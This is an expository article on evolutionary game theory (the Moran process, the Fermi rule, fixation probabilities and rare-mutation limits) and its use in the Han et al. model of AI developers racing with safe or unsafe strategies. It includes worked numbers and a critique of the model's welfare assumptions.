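# The Moran process and fixation probabilities in evolutionary models of AI races

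## The Moran process and the chance that one newcomer takes over

The Moran process is a mathematical model of a population of constant size. At every step, one member dies and a copy of some member replaces it. The statistician Patrick Moran devised it in 1958 to study how genes spread, and game theorists later adapted it to behaviour that people or organisations copy from one another. Since 2020, some models of competition between AI developers have used the same mathematics to calculate how likely it is that all developers end up cutting corners on safety after one starts doing so.

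These models treat the developers as a finite population of Z players who can copy one another. Each player has a strategy, such as always taking precautions or always skipping them, and a payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against itself and the others. With two strategies, A and B, the matrix has four entries. A player using A earns *a* against another A and *b* against a B; a player using B earns *c* against an A and *d* against another B.

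Suppose that everyone plays B, and one player switches to A at random, without having copied anybody. Biologists call this player a mutant. The number of A players then drifts up and down until either nobody plays A or everybody does. If everybody does, A has reached fixation. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that this happens starting from a single mutant.

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of the field, distinguish a genetic reading of such models from a cultural one, in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation. On the cultural reading, a death followed by a birth means that one developer drops its strategy and copies another's, without any strategic reasoning.

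### One birth, one death

Moran's original process had no selection. Earlier geneticists, including Sewall Wright, had used models in which each generation is replaced all at once. *On a Genetics Model of Moran* (Karlin and McGregor, 1962) describes a version in which each member of the new generation is an independent random draw from the old one. In Moran's process, individuals are instead born and die one at a time.

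Moran's *Some general results on random walks, with genetic applications* (1963) describes the process for a population in which every individual carries one of two gene variants. At each step, a random individual dies. Its replacement carries either variant with a probability equal to that variant's share of the population just before the death. Suppose 30 out of 100 individuals carry variant A. The count rises to 31 if a non-carrier dies and the replacement is a carrier, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It falls to 29 if a carrier dies and the replacement is a non-carrier, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7, also 0.21. Otherwise, the replacement has the same variant as the individual that died, and the count stays at 30.

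Random inheritance alone will eventually remove a population's variety. Moran wanted to calculate how fast this happens because geneticists were interested in how quickly real populations become homozygous, meaning that individuals carry two identical copies of a gene. (In the simple model, where individuals have only one copy, the equivalent is that everyone carries the same variant.) In his 1958 paper, Moran found that the rate was twice that in Wright's models.

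The one-at-a-time rule also makes the mathematics manageable. The number of A players can change by at most one per step, so a population can't get from three A players to ten without passing through every number in between. This makes the process a birth-death chain, and school algebra is enough to calculate its fixation probability.

### The neutral benchmark

The whole population will eventually descend from just one of the Z members present at the start. If the two strategies do equally well, each of those members is equally likely to be the common ancestor, so a lone mutant takes over with probability 1/Z. That is one in a hundred in a population of 100 and one in five in a population of five.

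A fixation probability means little until it is compared with the neutral benchmark of 1/Z, where Z is the population size. A 5% chance of takeover is high in a population of 100, where the benchmark is 1%, but low in a population of five, where it is 20%. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, therefore say that selection favours A replacing B when ρ is above 1/Z and opposes it when ρ is below.

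Neutral takeovers are slow as well as rare. Traulsen and Hauert's formula for fixation times implies that when a neutral mutant does take over, it needs Z(Z − 1) steps on average. That is 9,900 steps in a population of 100 and 20 in a population of five.

### The general formula

Once payoffs matter, the steps up and down are no longer equally likely. Traulsen and Hauert derive the result as follows. Write φ(i) for the probability that A takes over when i players already use it, T⁺(i) for the chance that the next step raises the count by one, and T⁻(i) for the chance that it lowers the count by one. Two values are known at once: φ(0) = 0, because A has died out, and φ(Z) = 1, because A has already won. In between, the chance of eventual success today must equal the average of the chances tomorrow:

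φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1)

Rearranging gives a rule for the gaps between neighbouring values:

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = T⁻(i) / T⁺(i)

So each gap is the previous gap multiplied by γ, the ratio of backward to forward steps. The first gap, from φ(0) to φ(1), is ρ itself. The second is γ(1)ρ, the third is γ(1)γ(2)ρ, and so on up to Z. All the gaps together must add up to 1, since they span the whole distance from φ(0) to φ(Z). Dividing through gives the fixation probability:

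ρ = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(Z − 1)]

If every γ equals 1, the bracket adds up to Z and the fixation probability equals the neutral benchmark, 1/Z. Because γ(1) appears in every product and γ(Z − 1) in only one, the fixation probability depends far more on what happens to a strategy while it is rare than on what happens once it is common.

The easiest case with selection is a fixed advantage. Suppose that a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness (Traulsen and Hauert suggest picturing a roulette wheel with bigger slices for fitter players), that A players have fitness r, and that B players have fitness 1. A step forward requires an A birth and a B death, a step back the reverse, and the head counts cancel when one divides the two. Every γ is then 1/r, and the sum is a geometric series:

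ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^Z)

A mutant with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) takes over a population of 100 with probability of about 0.091, nine times the neutral 0.01. In a population of five, the same advantage raises the probability only from the neutral 0.20 to about 0.24. Population size matters even more when the mutant is at a disadvantage. At r = 0.9, it has about three chances in a million of taking over a population of 100 but a 16% chance in a population of five, so a worse strategy can win by luck quite often when there are only a handful of players.

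### When fitness depends on who else is present

A fixed advantage is a poor description of a game. Whether it pays to cooperate, or to cut corners, depends on what the others are doing. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, brought this dependence into the Moran process. When i players use A, an A player meets i − 1 others of its own kind and Z − i of the other, so its fitness is

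f(i) = 1 − w + w [a(i − 1) + b(Z − i)] / (Z − 1)

and the fitness of a B player, g(i), follows in the same way from *c* and *d*. The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the game counts. At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and only chance operates; at w = 1 fitness is simply the average payoff. The ratio γ(i) becomes g(i)/f(i), and the general formula applies unchanged.

Their test case was the prisoner's dilemma, an old puzzle about cooperation. Two players who cooperate each earn R = 3, two who defect each earn P = 1, and a defector facing a cooperator earns T = 5 while the cooperator gets S = 0. The same pair plays ten rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, while always-defect defects in every round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and then defects for nine, so it finishes with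 9 and its opponent with 14. Two always-defect players earn 10 each.

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors thus earns 9 where the others earn about 10. Classical theory, which assumes an infinite population and no luck, gives such a player no hope. Tit-for-tat gains ground only if its share of the population already exceeds a threshold, the invasion barrier:

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d) = (10 − 9) / (30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17

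In a finite population, luck can carry a few tit-for-tat players over a barrier that low, and from there the payoffs do the rest. Nowak and colleagues found that for small w, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing always-defect whenever Z exceeds

(2a + b + c − 4d) / (a + 2b − c − 2d) = 43/14 ≈ 3.07

which means that four players are enough. Putting w = 0.1 into the full formula shows the change of sign:

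| Population size Z | Fixation probability of tit-for-tat | Neutral benchmark 1/Z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.100 |

Two or three players are too few because helping a rival in a tiny population puts a player at a disadvantage. With Z = 2, the mutant's only partner is also its only competitor, and the mutant scores 9 to its competitor's 14. Tit-for-tat's success with its own kind is irrelevant here because there is no other tit-for-tat player to meet. Longer games reduce the problem. Nowak and colleagues calculate that selection favours tit-for-tat in a population of three only if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds. The threshold falls to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and to three rounds in a very large one.

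Taylor and colleagues use the biologists' word "spite" for behaviour that lowers the payoffs of others as well as raising one's own, and find that it is strongest when there are only two players. In an example that isolates the effect, anyone who meets an A player earns 3 and anyone who meets a B player earns 1, whatever their own strategy. The two strategies do equally well in an infinite population. In a population of Z players, a lone A takes over with probability 1/(2Z) and a lone B with probability 3/(2Z), because an A player can't meet itself, so only others earn the 3 from meeting it.

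### The one-third law

The condition for tit-for-tat generalises to other pairs of strategies. Suppose that each of two strategies is the best reply to itself, so that each resists the other when common. If selection is weak and the population is large, a mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/Z exactly when its invasion barrier x* is below one third. Nowak and colleagues call this the one-third law. In terms of payoffs, the condition is a + 2b > c + 2d, which tit-for-tat satisfies, with 48 on the left and 34 on the right.

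The one-third fraction arises because the general formula gives more weight to early steps. Under weak selection, each γ(i) is roughly 1 minus w times A's payoff advantage when there are i A players. That advantage appears in Z − i of the products, so its weight shrinks steadily as A spreads. Averaged with those weights, the share of A players during an invasion is one third. Traulsen and Hauert give the intuition that an invader meets its own type about a third of the time and the residents two thirds of the time, so it has to earn more than the residents in that mixture. When the barrier lies between one third and two thirds, neither strategy has a better than neutral chance of replacing the other.

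Nowak and colleagues also used the benchmark to redefine stability. Under the classical definition, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a tiny fraction of mutants does worse than the residents. For a finite population, they require that a single mutant have lower fitness than the residents and that its fixation probability be below 1/Z. Always-defect meets the classical definition against tit-for-tat. Under weak selection, it fails the new one in any population of four or more, because a lone tit-for-tat player is at a disadvantage but takes over more often than a neutral mutant would. Stability can also depend on population size. In another of their examples, strategies A and B are both stable in the classical sense, but under the new definition only B is stable in populations of up to 12, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards.

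The one-third law requires both weak selection and a large population, and Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, show that the order in which one imposes these conditions matters. The law holds if selection is made very weak first and the population is then enlarged. If the population is enlarged first, a mutant that does worse than the residents while rare has a fixation probability below 1/Z, however low its barrier is. Traulsen and Hauert give the working condition that Z times w must be much smaller than 1. Taylor and colleagues give an example that doesn't meet this condition, in which payoffs count in full and the barrier is 2/9. The law would predict that the mutant beats the neutral benchmark in any large population, but it does so only when Z is between 10 and 76. In larger populations, selection against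 the mutant while it is rare is too strong for chance to overcome.

Within its limits the law is fairly robust. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, find that it holds for every version of the Moran process in which fitness responds to small payoffs at a non-zero rate. They had to construct rather artificial fitness functions to break it. They also warn that weak-selection results do not in general carry over to stronger selection, which is a problem for modelling companies, whose fortunes may depend heavily on the game. The Moran process has no similarly simple formulas for stronger selection, but the Fermi rule does. Under this rule, one player compares payoffs with another and copies the other with a probability that rises with the other's payoff advantage.

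## Copying by comparison: the Fermi rule, rare mutations and long-run frequencies

In the Moran process, the player who drops its strategy is chosen at random, so the most successful player is as likely to change as the least successful. That may suit organisms that die by accident, but a person or company deciding whether to copy a rival will usually also consider how well it is doing itself. A second difficulty is that fitness must stay above zero, so selection can only be so strong when payoffs can be negative, as Traulsen and Hauert point out.

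Models of social learning therefore often replace birth and death with a comparison between two players. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out the mathematics of a version in which one player copies another with probability

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage)]

Under the Fermi rule, a player copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's payoff minus their own. The rule is named after the Fermi function, which is what physicists call this curve. The selection intensity β, which can't be negative, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If β is 0.1 and the other player earns 10 more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. It is 0.5 if the two earn the same and 0.27 if the other player earns 10 less, so players often copy somebody who is doing worse. At β = 1, they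 copy a player who earns 10 less only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

### What β measures

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the payoff scale. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, note that multiplying every payoff by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, while adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. If a modeller switches from millions of dollars to thousands, for example, a β of 0.1 has to become 0.0001 to describe the same behaviour.

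The strength of selection at a given β also depends on whether payoffs are totals or averages, so a reader who compares β across papers without checking the convention can easily mistake strong selection for weak. Traulsen and colleagues add up what a player earns from all the others, whereas many later papers take the average, which weakens the effect of the same β by a factor of Z − 1. In one example from Traulsen and colleagues, a prisoner's dilemma among 20 players, a defector's total is always 21 higher than a cooperator's. At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.36%, far below the neutral 5%. With average payoffs, the gap is only about 1.1, and the probability at the same β is 4.5%.

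### Fixation probabilities at any selection intensity

Let Δ(i) be A's average payoff minus B's when i players use A. The number of A players rises if a B player compares itself with an A player and copies it, and falls if the reverse happens. The two kinds of pairing are equally likely, so they cancel in the ratio of backward to forward steps:

γ(i) = [1 + exp(−βΔ(i))] / [1 + exp(βΔ(i))] = exp(−βΔ(i))

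Multiplying exponentials only requires adding their exponents. The general formula for the fixation probability becomes

ρ = 1 / [1 + e^(−βS(1)) + e^(−βS(2)) + … + e^(−βS(Z − 1))]

where S(k) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(k). This is exact for any β. Applied to the earlier game between tit-for-tat and always-defect, with ten players and average payoffs, it gives:

| Selection intensity β | Tit-for-tat takes over from always-defect | Always-defect takes over from tit-for-tat |
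|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.116 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.122 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | practically 0 |

As the selection strength β increases, tit-for-tat's chance of taking over first rises and then collapses. A lone tit-for-tat player earns about 1.4 less than the defectors, but once there are two, they earn more than the defectors. Under moderately strong selection, the lone player still has a fair chance of being copied, and after that tit-for-tat spreads reliably. Under very strong selection, hardly anybody copies the lone player.

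For small β, the step ratio is roughly 1 − βΔ(i), the same as in the Moran process with w in place of β. The two models then agree, and the one-third law holds for both. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues show that this agreement generally ends at the next order of approximation, in β². The models agree exactly at every β if fitness in the Moran process is an exponential function of payoff. With the usual linear fitness, they can differ even at values that look small. With ten players and w = 0.1, tit-for-tat had a fixation probability of 0.152 in the Moran process and 0.191 under the Fermi rule. Payoffs of around 10 raise everyone's fitness to nearly 2 in the Moran process, which shrinks the relative differences in fitness, whereas the general level of payoffs has no effect under the Fermi rule.

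### Which strategy is likelier to replace the other

Which strategy prevails in the long run depends on whether A is more likely to replace B than B is to replace A, not on whether either probability exceeds the neutral benchmark.

The derivation uses the gaps between neighbouring values of φ. The last gap, from φ(Z − 1) to φ(Z) = 1, is the chance that A fails when only one B player is left, which is the same as B's fixation probability. It equals A's fixation probability multiplied by every γ from first to last. Under the Fermi rule, therefore,

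ρ(B) / ρ(A) = exp(−β[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(Z − 1)])

Each Δ(i) is [a(i − 1) + b(Z − i) − ci − d(Z − i − 1)] / (Z − 1). Summed over all i, the multipliers of *a* and *d* each come to (Z − 1)(Z − 2)/2, and those of *b* and *c* to Z(Z − 1)/2. The sum of the payoff differences is then half of (Z − 2)a + Zb − Zc − (Z − 2)d. A is likelier to replace B than the reverse exactly when this is positive:

(Z − 2)a + Zb > Zc + (Z − 2)d

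β has dropped out. It can magnify the difference between the two probabilities but can't reverse it. For tit-for-tat and always-defect with ten players, the left side is 330 and the right side 220.

*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) shows that the condition holds for a wide class of processes in which only payoff differences matter. For the Moran process with linear fitness, which is outside this class, the condition is guaranteed only under weak selection.

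In a large population, the condition simplifies to a + b > c + d. This is the usual definition of risk dominance, under which A is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play A or B. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, the condition means that A's invasion barrier is below one half. If the barrier is between one third and one half, A is therefore risk-dominant, but its fixation probability under weak selection does not exceed the neutral benchmark. In finite populations, one can also call A risk-dominant whenever it is more likely to replace B than the reverse, which is the exact condition above.

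The distinction matters when there are few players. Antal and colleagues give an example with a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. A is favoured in large populations because a + b = 13 is greater than c + d = 12, but B is favoured in any population of 17 or fewer. The correction arises because players don't meet themselves. If they did, a + b > c + d would be the exact condition at every population size.

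A risk-dominant strategy can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose a = 5, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 3. Everyone earns 5 if all play A and only 3 if all play B. B is still risk-dominant, because an A player who meets a B player gets nothing. Copying favours B here at every positive β.

### The rare-mutation limit

Once a population is uniform, copying alone can't change it. Modellers studying the long run therefore let a mutant appear with a small probability μ at each step. If μ is small enough, each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time in uniform states and occasionally jumps from one to another.

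Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that one can ignore the mixed states in the limit of rare mutations. The chance of a jump from all-B to all-A is the chance that an A mutant appears times the chance that it takes over. These jump rates determine the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the population spends in each uniform state. Mixtures of three or more strategies become negligible even faster than mixtures of two, so one needs only the fixation probabilities for each pair of strategies.

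Suppose, with invented numbers, that an A mutant takes over a B population with probability 0.06, that a B mutant takes over an A population with probability 0.02, and that one mutant appears every 1,000 steps. An all-B population then lasts about 16,700 steps on average before it turns into an all-A population, which lasts 50,000. The population spends three quarters of its time at all-A. The general formula for two strategies is

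share of time at all-A = ρ(A) / [ρ(A) + ρ(B)]

The mutation rate cancels as long as it is the same in both directions. If A players experimented three times as often as B players, the population would spend half its time in each state. Fudenberg and Imhof stress this dependence on relative mutation rates because some mistakes in a learning model may be much more likely than others.

In the tit-for-tat example, the population spends 63% of its time playing tit-for-tat when β is 0.01 and 99.6% when β is 0.1. At β = 5, the share is practically 100%, but only about one tit-for-tat mutant in 1,500 takes over the population, so a population that starts with everybody defecting would stay that way for a very long time. Long-run shares are a poor forecast in such cases. Antal and colleagues give a similar warning about strong selection in games where each strategy is the best reply to itself.

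With three strategies, the same method needs six fixation probabilities. Fudenberg and Imhof work through a game, using the Moran process, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself and players who all use strategy 1, 2 or 3 earn 1, 2.5 or 4 respectively. The long-run shares depend heavily on population size and on who experiments:

| Population size Z | Mutation | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
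|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | equal for all | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 | equal for all | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 100 times rarer from strategy 2 | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 100 times rarer from strategy 2 | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

With ten players and equal mutation, the population spends most of its time at the strategy that pays least.

A third strategy can also keep the population cycling. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, added players who always cooperate to the contest between tit-for-tat and always-defect. The population went from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. Once nobody defects, unconditional cooperators do at least as well as tit-for-tat players and can displace them, after which defectors can invade. Always-defect is the only one of the three that is strictly the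 best reply to itself, but the population can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

### How rare mutations have to be

Under the Fermi rule, a neutral mutant takes over or dies out after an average of about 21 steps in a population of five and about 1,035 in a population of 100, according to Altrock and Traulsen's formula. To keep the population uniform 99% of the time, the average gap between mutations has to be roughly 100 times as long, or about 2,100 steps for five players and 104,000 for 100.

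Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, derived a general bound on the mutation rate that keeps the rare-mutation approximation close to the true long-run distribution. Unless the game lets the two strategies coexist, a mutation rate below the order of 1/(Z ln Z) is enough. The proof assumes that Z is large compared with β times the payoffs. The expression 1/(Z ln Z) gives only the scaling with population size. The bound is also proportional to the permitted error, so halving that error means halving the mutation rate.

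Coexistence is a much harder case because, if each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, selection pushes the population towards a mixture and keeps it there. Chance will eventually make a finite population uniform, but Traulsen and Hauert report that the average wait grows exponentially with both population size and selection intensity. In an example from Traulsen and colleagues with 20 players at β = 0.05, cooperators have roughly a 15% chance of taking over whether they start as a quarter or three quarters of the population, because the population moves to the middle first.

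For such games, Wu and colleagues find that the mutation rate has to be below the order of e^(−Z)/√Z. Leaving out constants, that is about one in 70,000 steps for ten players, against one in 23 for other games. For 100 players, it is less than one in 10⁴⁴, which makes the approximation useless unless selection is very weak. (If β is only of the order of 1/Z, the milder bound applies to every game.)

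What counts as rare also depends on how often players reconsider their strategies. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) notes that this makes the rare-mutation condition hard to interpret in models of learning. If five players each reconsider once a year, one mutation in 2,100 steps means one experiment in about 420 years.

Part of the theory still holds when mutation is frequent. Antal and colleagues prove that, with two strategies and mutation equally likely in both directions, the condition for A to be more likely to replace B than the reverse also determines which strategy is more common on average, at any mutation rate and any β. Very frequent mutation keeps the population near an even split, and the condition is then that A earns more than B at that split. The exact shares do change with the mutation rate.

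With three or more strategies, even their ranking by long-run share can depend on β. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) generated random payoff matrices for three strategies and calculated long-run shares under the Fermi rule with rare mutations. In about a quarter of the games, the relative ranking of at least two strategies changed as β increased, and such changes became more common as the number of strategies grew. They also used the Moran process to analyse a game about contributing to a common fund. In that game, players who punish free-riders were the most common type under weak selection, but free-riders became more common than punishers at moderate intensities.

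Wu and colleagues prove that in some three-strategy games, the strategies get equal shares under both very weak and very strong selection but change rank in between. A model with three strategies, such as always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe, therefore needs testing across a range of β.

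## The AI race game and when unsafe development takes over

In *To Regulate or Not* (2019; journal version 2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues built a model of this kind for developers racing to dominate some area of AI. The model uses the Fermi rule with rare mutations and three strategies: always SAFE (AS), always UNSAFE (AU) and conditionally SAFE (CS), which starts SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. The group has since extended the model several times.

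### How the payoffs arise

Two developers from a population of Z race each other over W steps. In every round, each of them chooses a move. SAFE costs c and takes a developer one step forward, while UNSAFE costs nothing and takes it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. An AS player therefore needs W rounds to finish and an AU player only W/s. (In later versions the race ends at random, after W rounds on average.)

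Each round also brings in a benefit b from products already on the market, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed. With probability pfo, an UNSAFE player's corner-cutting comes to light. That player then earns nothing in the round, and the rival takes the whole market unless it has been exposed too. With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and pfo = 0.5, a round pays:

| Own move | Rival's move | Payoff per round | Value |
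|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − pfo)b/(s + 1) + pfo·b − c | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − pfo)sb/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − pfo²)b/2 | 1.5 |

At this level of detection, a SAFE player earns more per round against an UNSAFE rival than against a SAFE one, because it captures the whole market half the time.

The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and two who finish together share it. Playing UNSAFE can cause a setback that wipes out everything a developer has earned. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a setback with probability pr, and this probability is meant to fall in proportion to how often a developer plays UNSAFE.

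Han and colleagues average all payoffs over the number of rounds. In their "early regime", the prize is large and can be won soon. With B = 10,000, W = 100 and pr = 0.6, two AS players each get half the prize, or 50 per round, plus the round payoff of 1. An AU player facing AS finishes in 67 rounds and wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, but keeps its earnings only 40% of the time.

| | Against AS | Against AU |
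|---|---|---|
| AS earns | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 1.8 |
| AU earns | (1 − pr)(sB/W + 1.2) = 60.48 | (1 − pr)(sB/(2W) + 1.5) = 30.6 |

CS hardly differs from AS in this race. It falls behind AU in the first round and never catches up, so it earns 1.5 per round against AU and no prize. Losing the first round therefore hurts CS much more than it hurt tit-for-tat.

### One unsafe developer among a hundred

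Suppose that 99 developers play AS and one switches to AU. The newcomer earns 60.48, while the others average 50.50, since each of them occasionally meets the newcomer. At β = 0.1, the ratio of backward to forward steps is e^(−0.998), or 0.369. AU's advantage grows slightly as it spreads, so the later ratios are smaller still. The general formula gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + 0.369 + 0.133 + 0.047 + 0.016 + …) ≈ 0.635

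A single unsafe developer (AU) among 99 safe ones (AS) has a 63.5% chance of eventually being imitated by all of them, compared with a neutral benchmark of 1%, where only chance decides which strategy spreads. A diagram in the paper shows a slightly lower figure, 62.4 times the neutral benchmark. A lone AS player in an AU population has a chance of about one in 10⁸⁴ of taking over.

The 63.5% takeover probability depends heavily on β, for which Han and colleagues have no data. At β = 0.01 it drops to about 11%, and at β = 1 takeover is practically certain. They use risk dominance, which doesn't depend on β, to find where copying favours each strategy.

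### The thresholds

When the prize is large, one can ignore the round payoffs. All-SAFE then pays developers more than all-UNSAFE if B/(2W) is greater than (1 − pr)sB/(2W), which simplifies to

pr > 1 − 1/s

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. In other words, the risk has to outweigh the gain in speed.

Copying favours SAFE if AS is risk-dominant, which in a large population means that its two payoffs add up to more than AU's. AS gets B/(2W) against its own kind and practically nothing against AU. AU gets (1 − pr) times sB/W against AS and half as much against its own kind. The condition is therefore

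pr > 1 − 1/(3s)

or 0.78 for s = 1.5. The condition for CS is the same. Between 0.33 and 0.78 lies what the authors call the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if everyone played SAFE but copying leads to UNSAFE. They call the region above it the compliance zone and the region below it the innovation zone, and argue that only the dilemma zone needs regulation.

Ordinary game theory gives a third threshold for pr. AS is the better reply to AS if B/(2W) exceeds (1 − pr)sB/W, which requires pr to be above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67.

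| Setback risk pr, with s = 1.5 | Pays developers more | Favoured by copying | Best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | all UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE against either strategy |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | all SAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE against either strategy |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | all SAFE | UNSAFE | each strategy against itself |
| Above 0.78 | all SAFE | SAFE | each strategy against itself, up to about 0.98 |

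The dilemma zone has two parts. Up to 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer gains by choosing UNSAFE whatever its rival does. From 0.67 to 0.78, no developer gains by being the first to abandon SAFE, so all-SAFE and all-UNSAFE are both stable in the ordinary sense, and only the random process favors one over the other.

Unsafe development can be extremely slow to take over. At pr = 0.75, a single AU player among AS players earns 37.8 to their 50.5, and selection doesn't favor AU until it makes up about 43% of the population. With β = 0.1 and Z = 100, AU takes over about once in six trillion attempts. In the model, the population is still all-UNSAFE nearly all the time, because AS takes over from AU even more rarely. Even at β = 0.01, AU's probability of taking over is 0.0015, about a seventh of the neutral benchmark.

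The compliance zone has the reverse problem. At pr = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a lone AS player takes over an AU population about once in 1,060 attempts, a tenth of the neutral rate. An industry that starts out unsafe could stay unsafe for a long time, even though the long-run share of SAFE is close to 100%.

### The late race and the case for taking risks

If the race is long enough, the prize hardly matters from round to round. Han and colleagues set W to 1,000,000, which makes half the prize worth only 0.005 per round. Speed then has little effect, and detection becomes important. At pr = 0.4, the population spends its time as follows:

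| Detection probability pfo | AU | AS | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0% | SAFE strategies hold the rest | SAFE strategies hold the rest |

With pfo at 0.1, developers earn about 1.0 per round if all play SAFE and 1.19 if all play UNSAFE, after allowing for setbacks. Copying nevertheless keeps them at a safe strategy 87% of the time. This is also a dilemma zone, but here developers earn more if all play UNSAFE. The zone runs from a setback risk of about 0.25, above which CS is risk-dominant over AU, to 0.49, above which developers earn more if all play SAFE. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this zone, for example by monitoring less.

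That conclusion depends on a questionable entry in the payoff matrix. A CS player facing AU plays UNSAFE from the second round on, yet its payoff in the matrix includes no setback risk. Later papers by the group base this risk on the *winning* team's unsafe rounds, and CS never wins against AU. But in the late race, the income from each round is what matters, and CS keeps all of its income while AU loses 40% on average. If CS faced the same risk as AU, its payoff against AU would fall from 1.98 to 1.19. AU would then be risk-dominant, and its share of the time in the same calculation would rise from 13% to about 73%. The early race would hardly change, because CS earns so little against AU there.

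### Whose welfare?

The claim that some races need more risk-taking also depends on the definition of welfare, which in this model is the developers' average payoff. Customers and bystanders have no payoffs, so an accident that harms them counts only through the developer's lost earnings. At pr = 0.2 in the early race, each developer earns 61.2 per round if all play UNSAFE and 51 if all play SAFE. Harm to outsiders worth more than 10.2 per developer per round would reverse the ranking. The model also omits any benefits outsiders might get from faster progress. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models more generally for neglecting the social context of AI development and concentrating on winner-takes-all races.

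Even for the developers, the advantage of all-UNSAFE in the early race comes from averaging payoffs over rounds. Over a whole race, two AS players earn 5,100 each, while two AU players earn 5,100 × (1 − pr) each, which is less at any positive risk. The AU players earn more per round only because they finish sooner. Averaging per round makes sense if they can then enter another equally valuable race, but it is an odd way to value a single race for supremacy. With payoffs counted per race, the dilemma zone would run from 0 to about 0.66, and there would be no innovation zone.

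Han and colleagues address part of the welfare objection in an appendix, where an AU player's setback also destroys a fraction γ of a SAFE rival's payoff. The early thresholds do not change, since a SAFE player has almost no payoff to lose against AU. In the late race, sharing the damage makes UNSAFE more common, because caution no longer protects a developer from its rival's accidents. If γ = 1, the late dilemma zone disappears.

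This is only a partial answer. The victims are still competitors in the race, and the payoff when two AU players meet doesn't change, so neither suffers from the other's setback. If the two had independent setbacks and either one wiped out both players' earnings, each would keep them with probability (1 − pr)². All-SAFE would then have the higher payoff in the early race at risks above 1 − 1/√s, or 0.18, instead of 0.33.

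### More than two teams

The appendix also extends the race to N teams at a time. (N is the number of teams in one race, not the population size Z.) A lone UNSAFE team wins the whole prize, and several share it. SAFE teams get a share only if every team in the race plays SAFE. Adding up the payoffs over all possible mixtures gives a new condition for copying to favour SAFE in the early race:

pr > 1 − 1/(sN[1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N])

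With s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 for two teams to 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. The risk above which developers do better if they all play SAFE stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows to cover nearly all risks above 0.33. Han and colleagues explain that a larger race is more likely to include at least one team that plays UNSAFE, and one such team is enough to deprive all the SAFE teams of the prize.

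In the late race, adding teams instead shifts the developers' interests towards unsafe development. The teams split a fixed market worth b, but each SAFE team bears the full safety cost c, so four SAFE teams would only break even with b = 4 and c = 1. As the number of teams grows, all-UNSAFE therefore gives developers a higher payoff than all-SAFE over a wider range of risks.

### Incentives, pledges and networks

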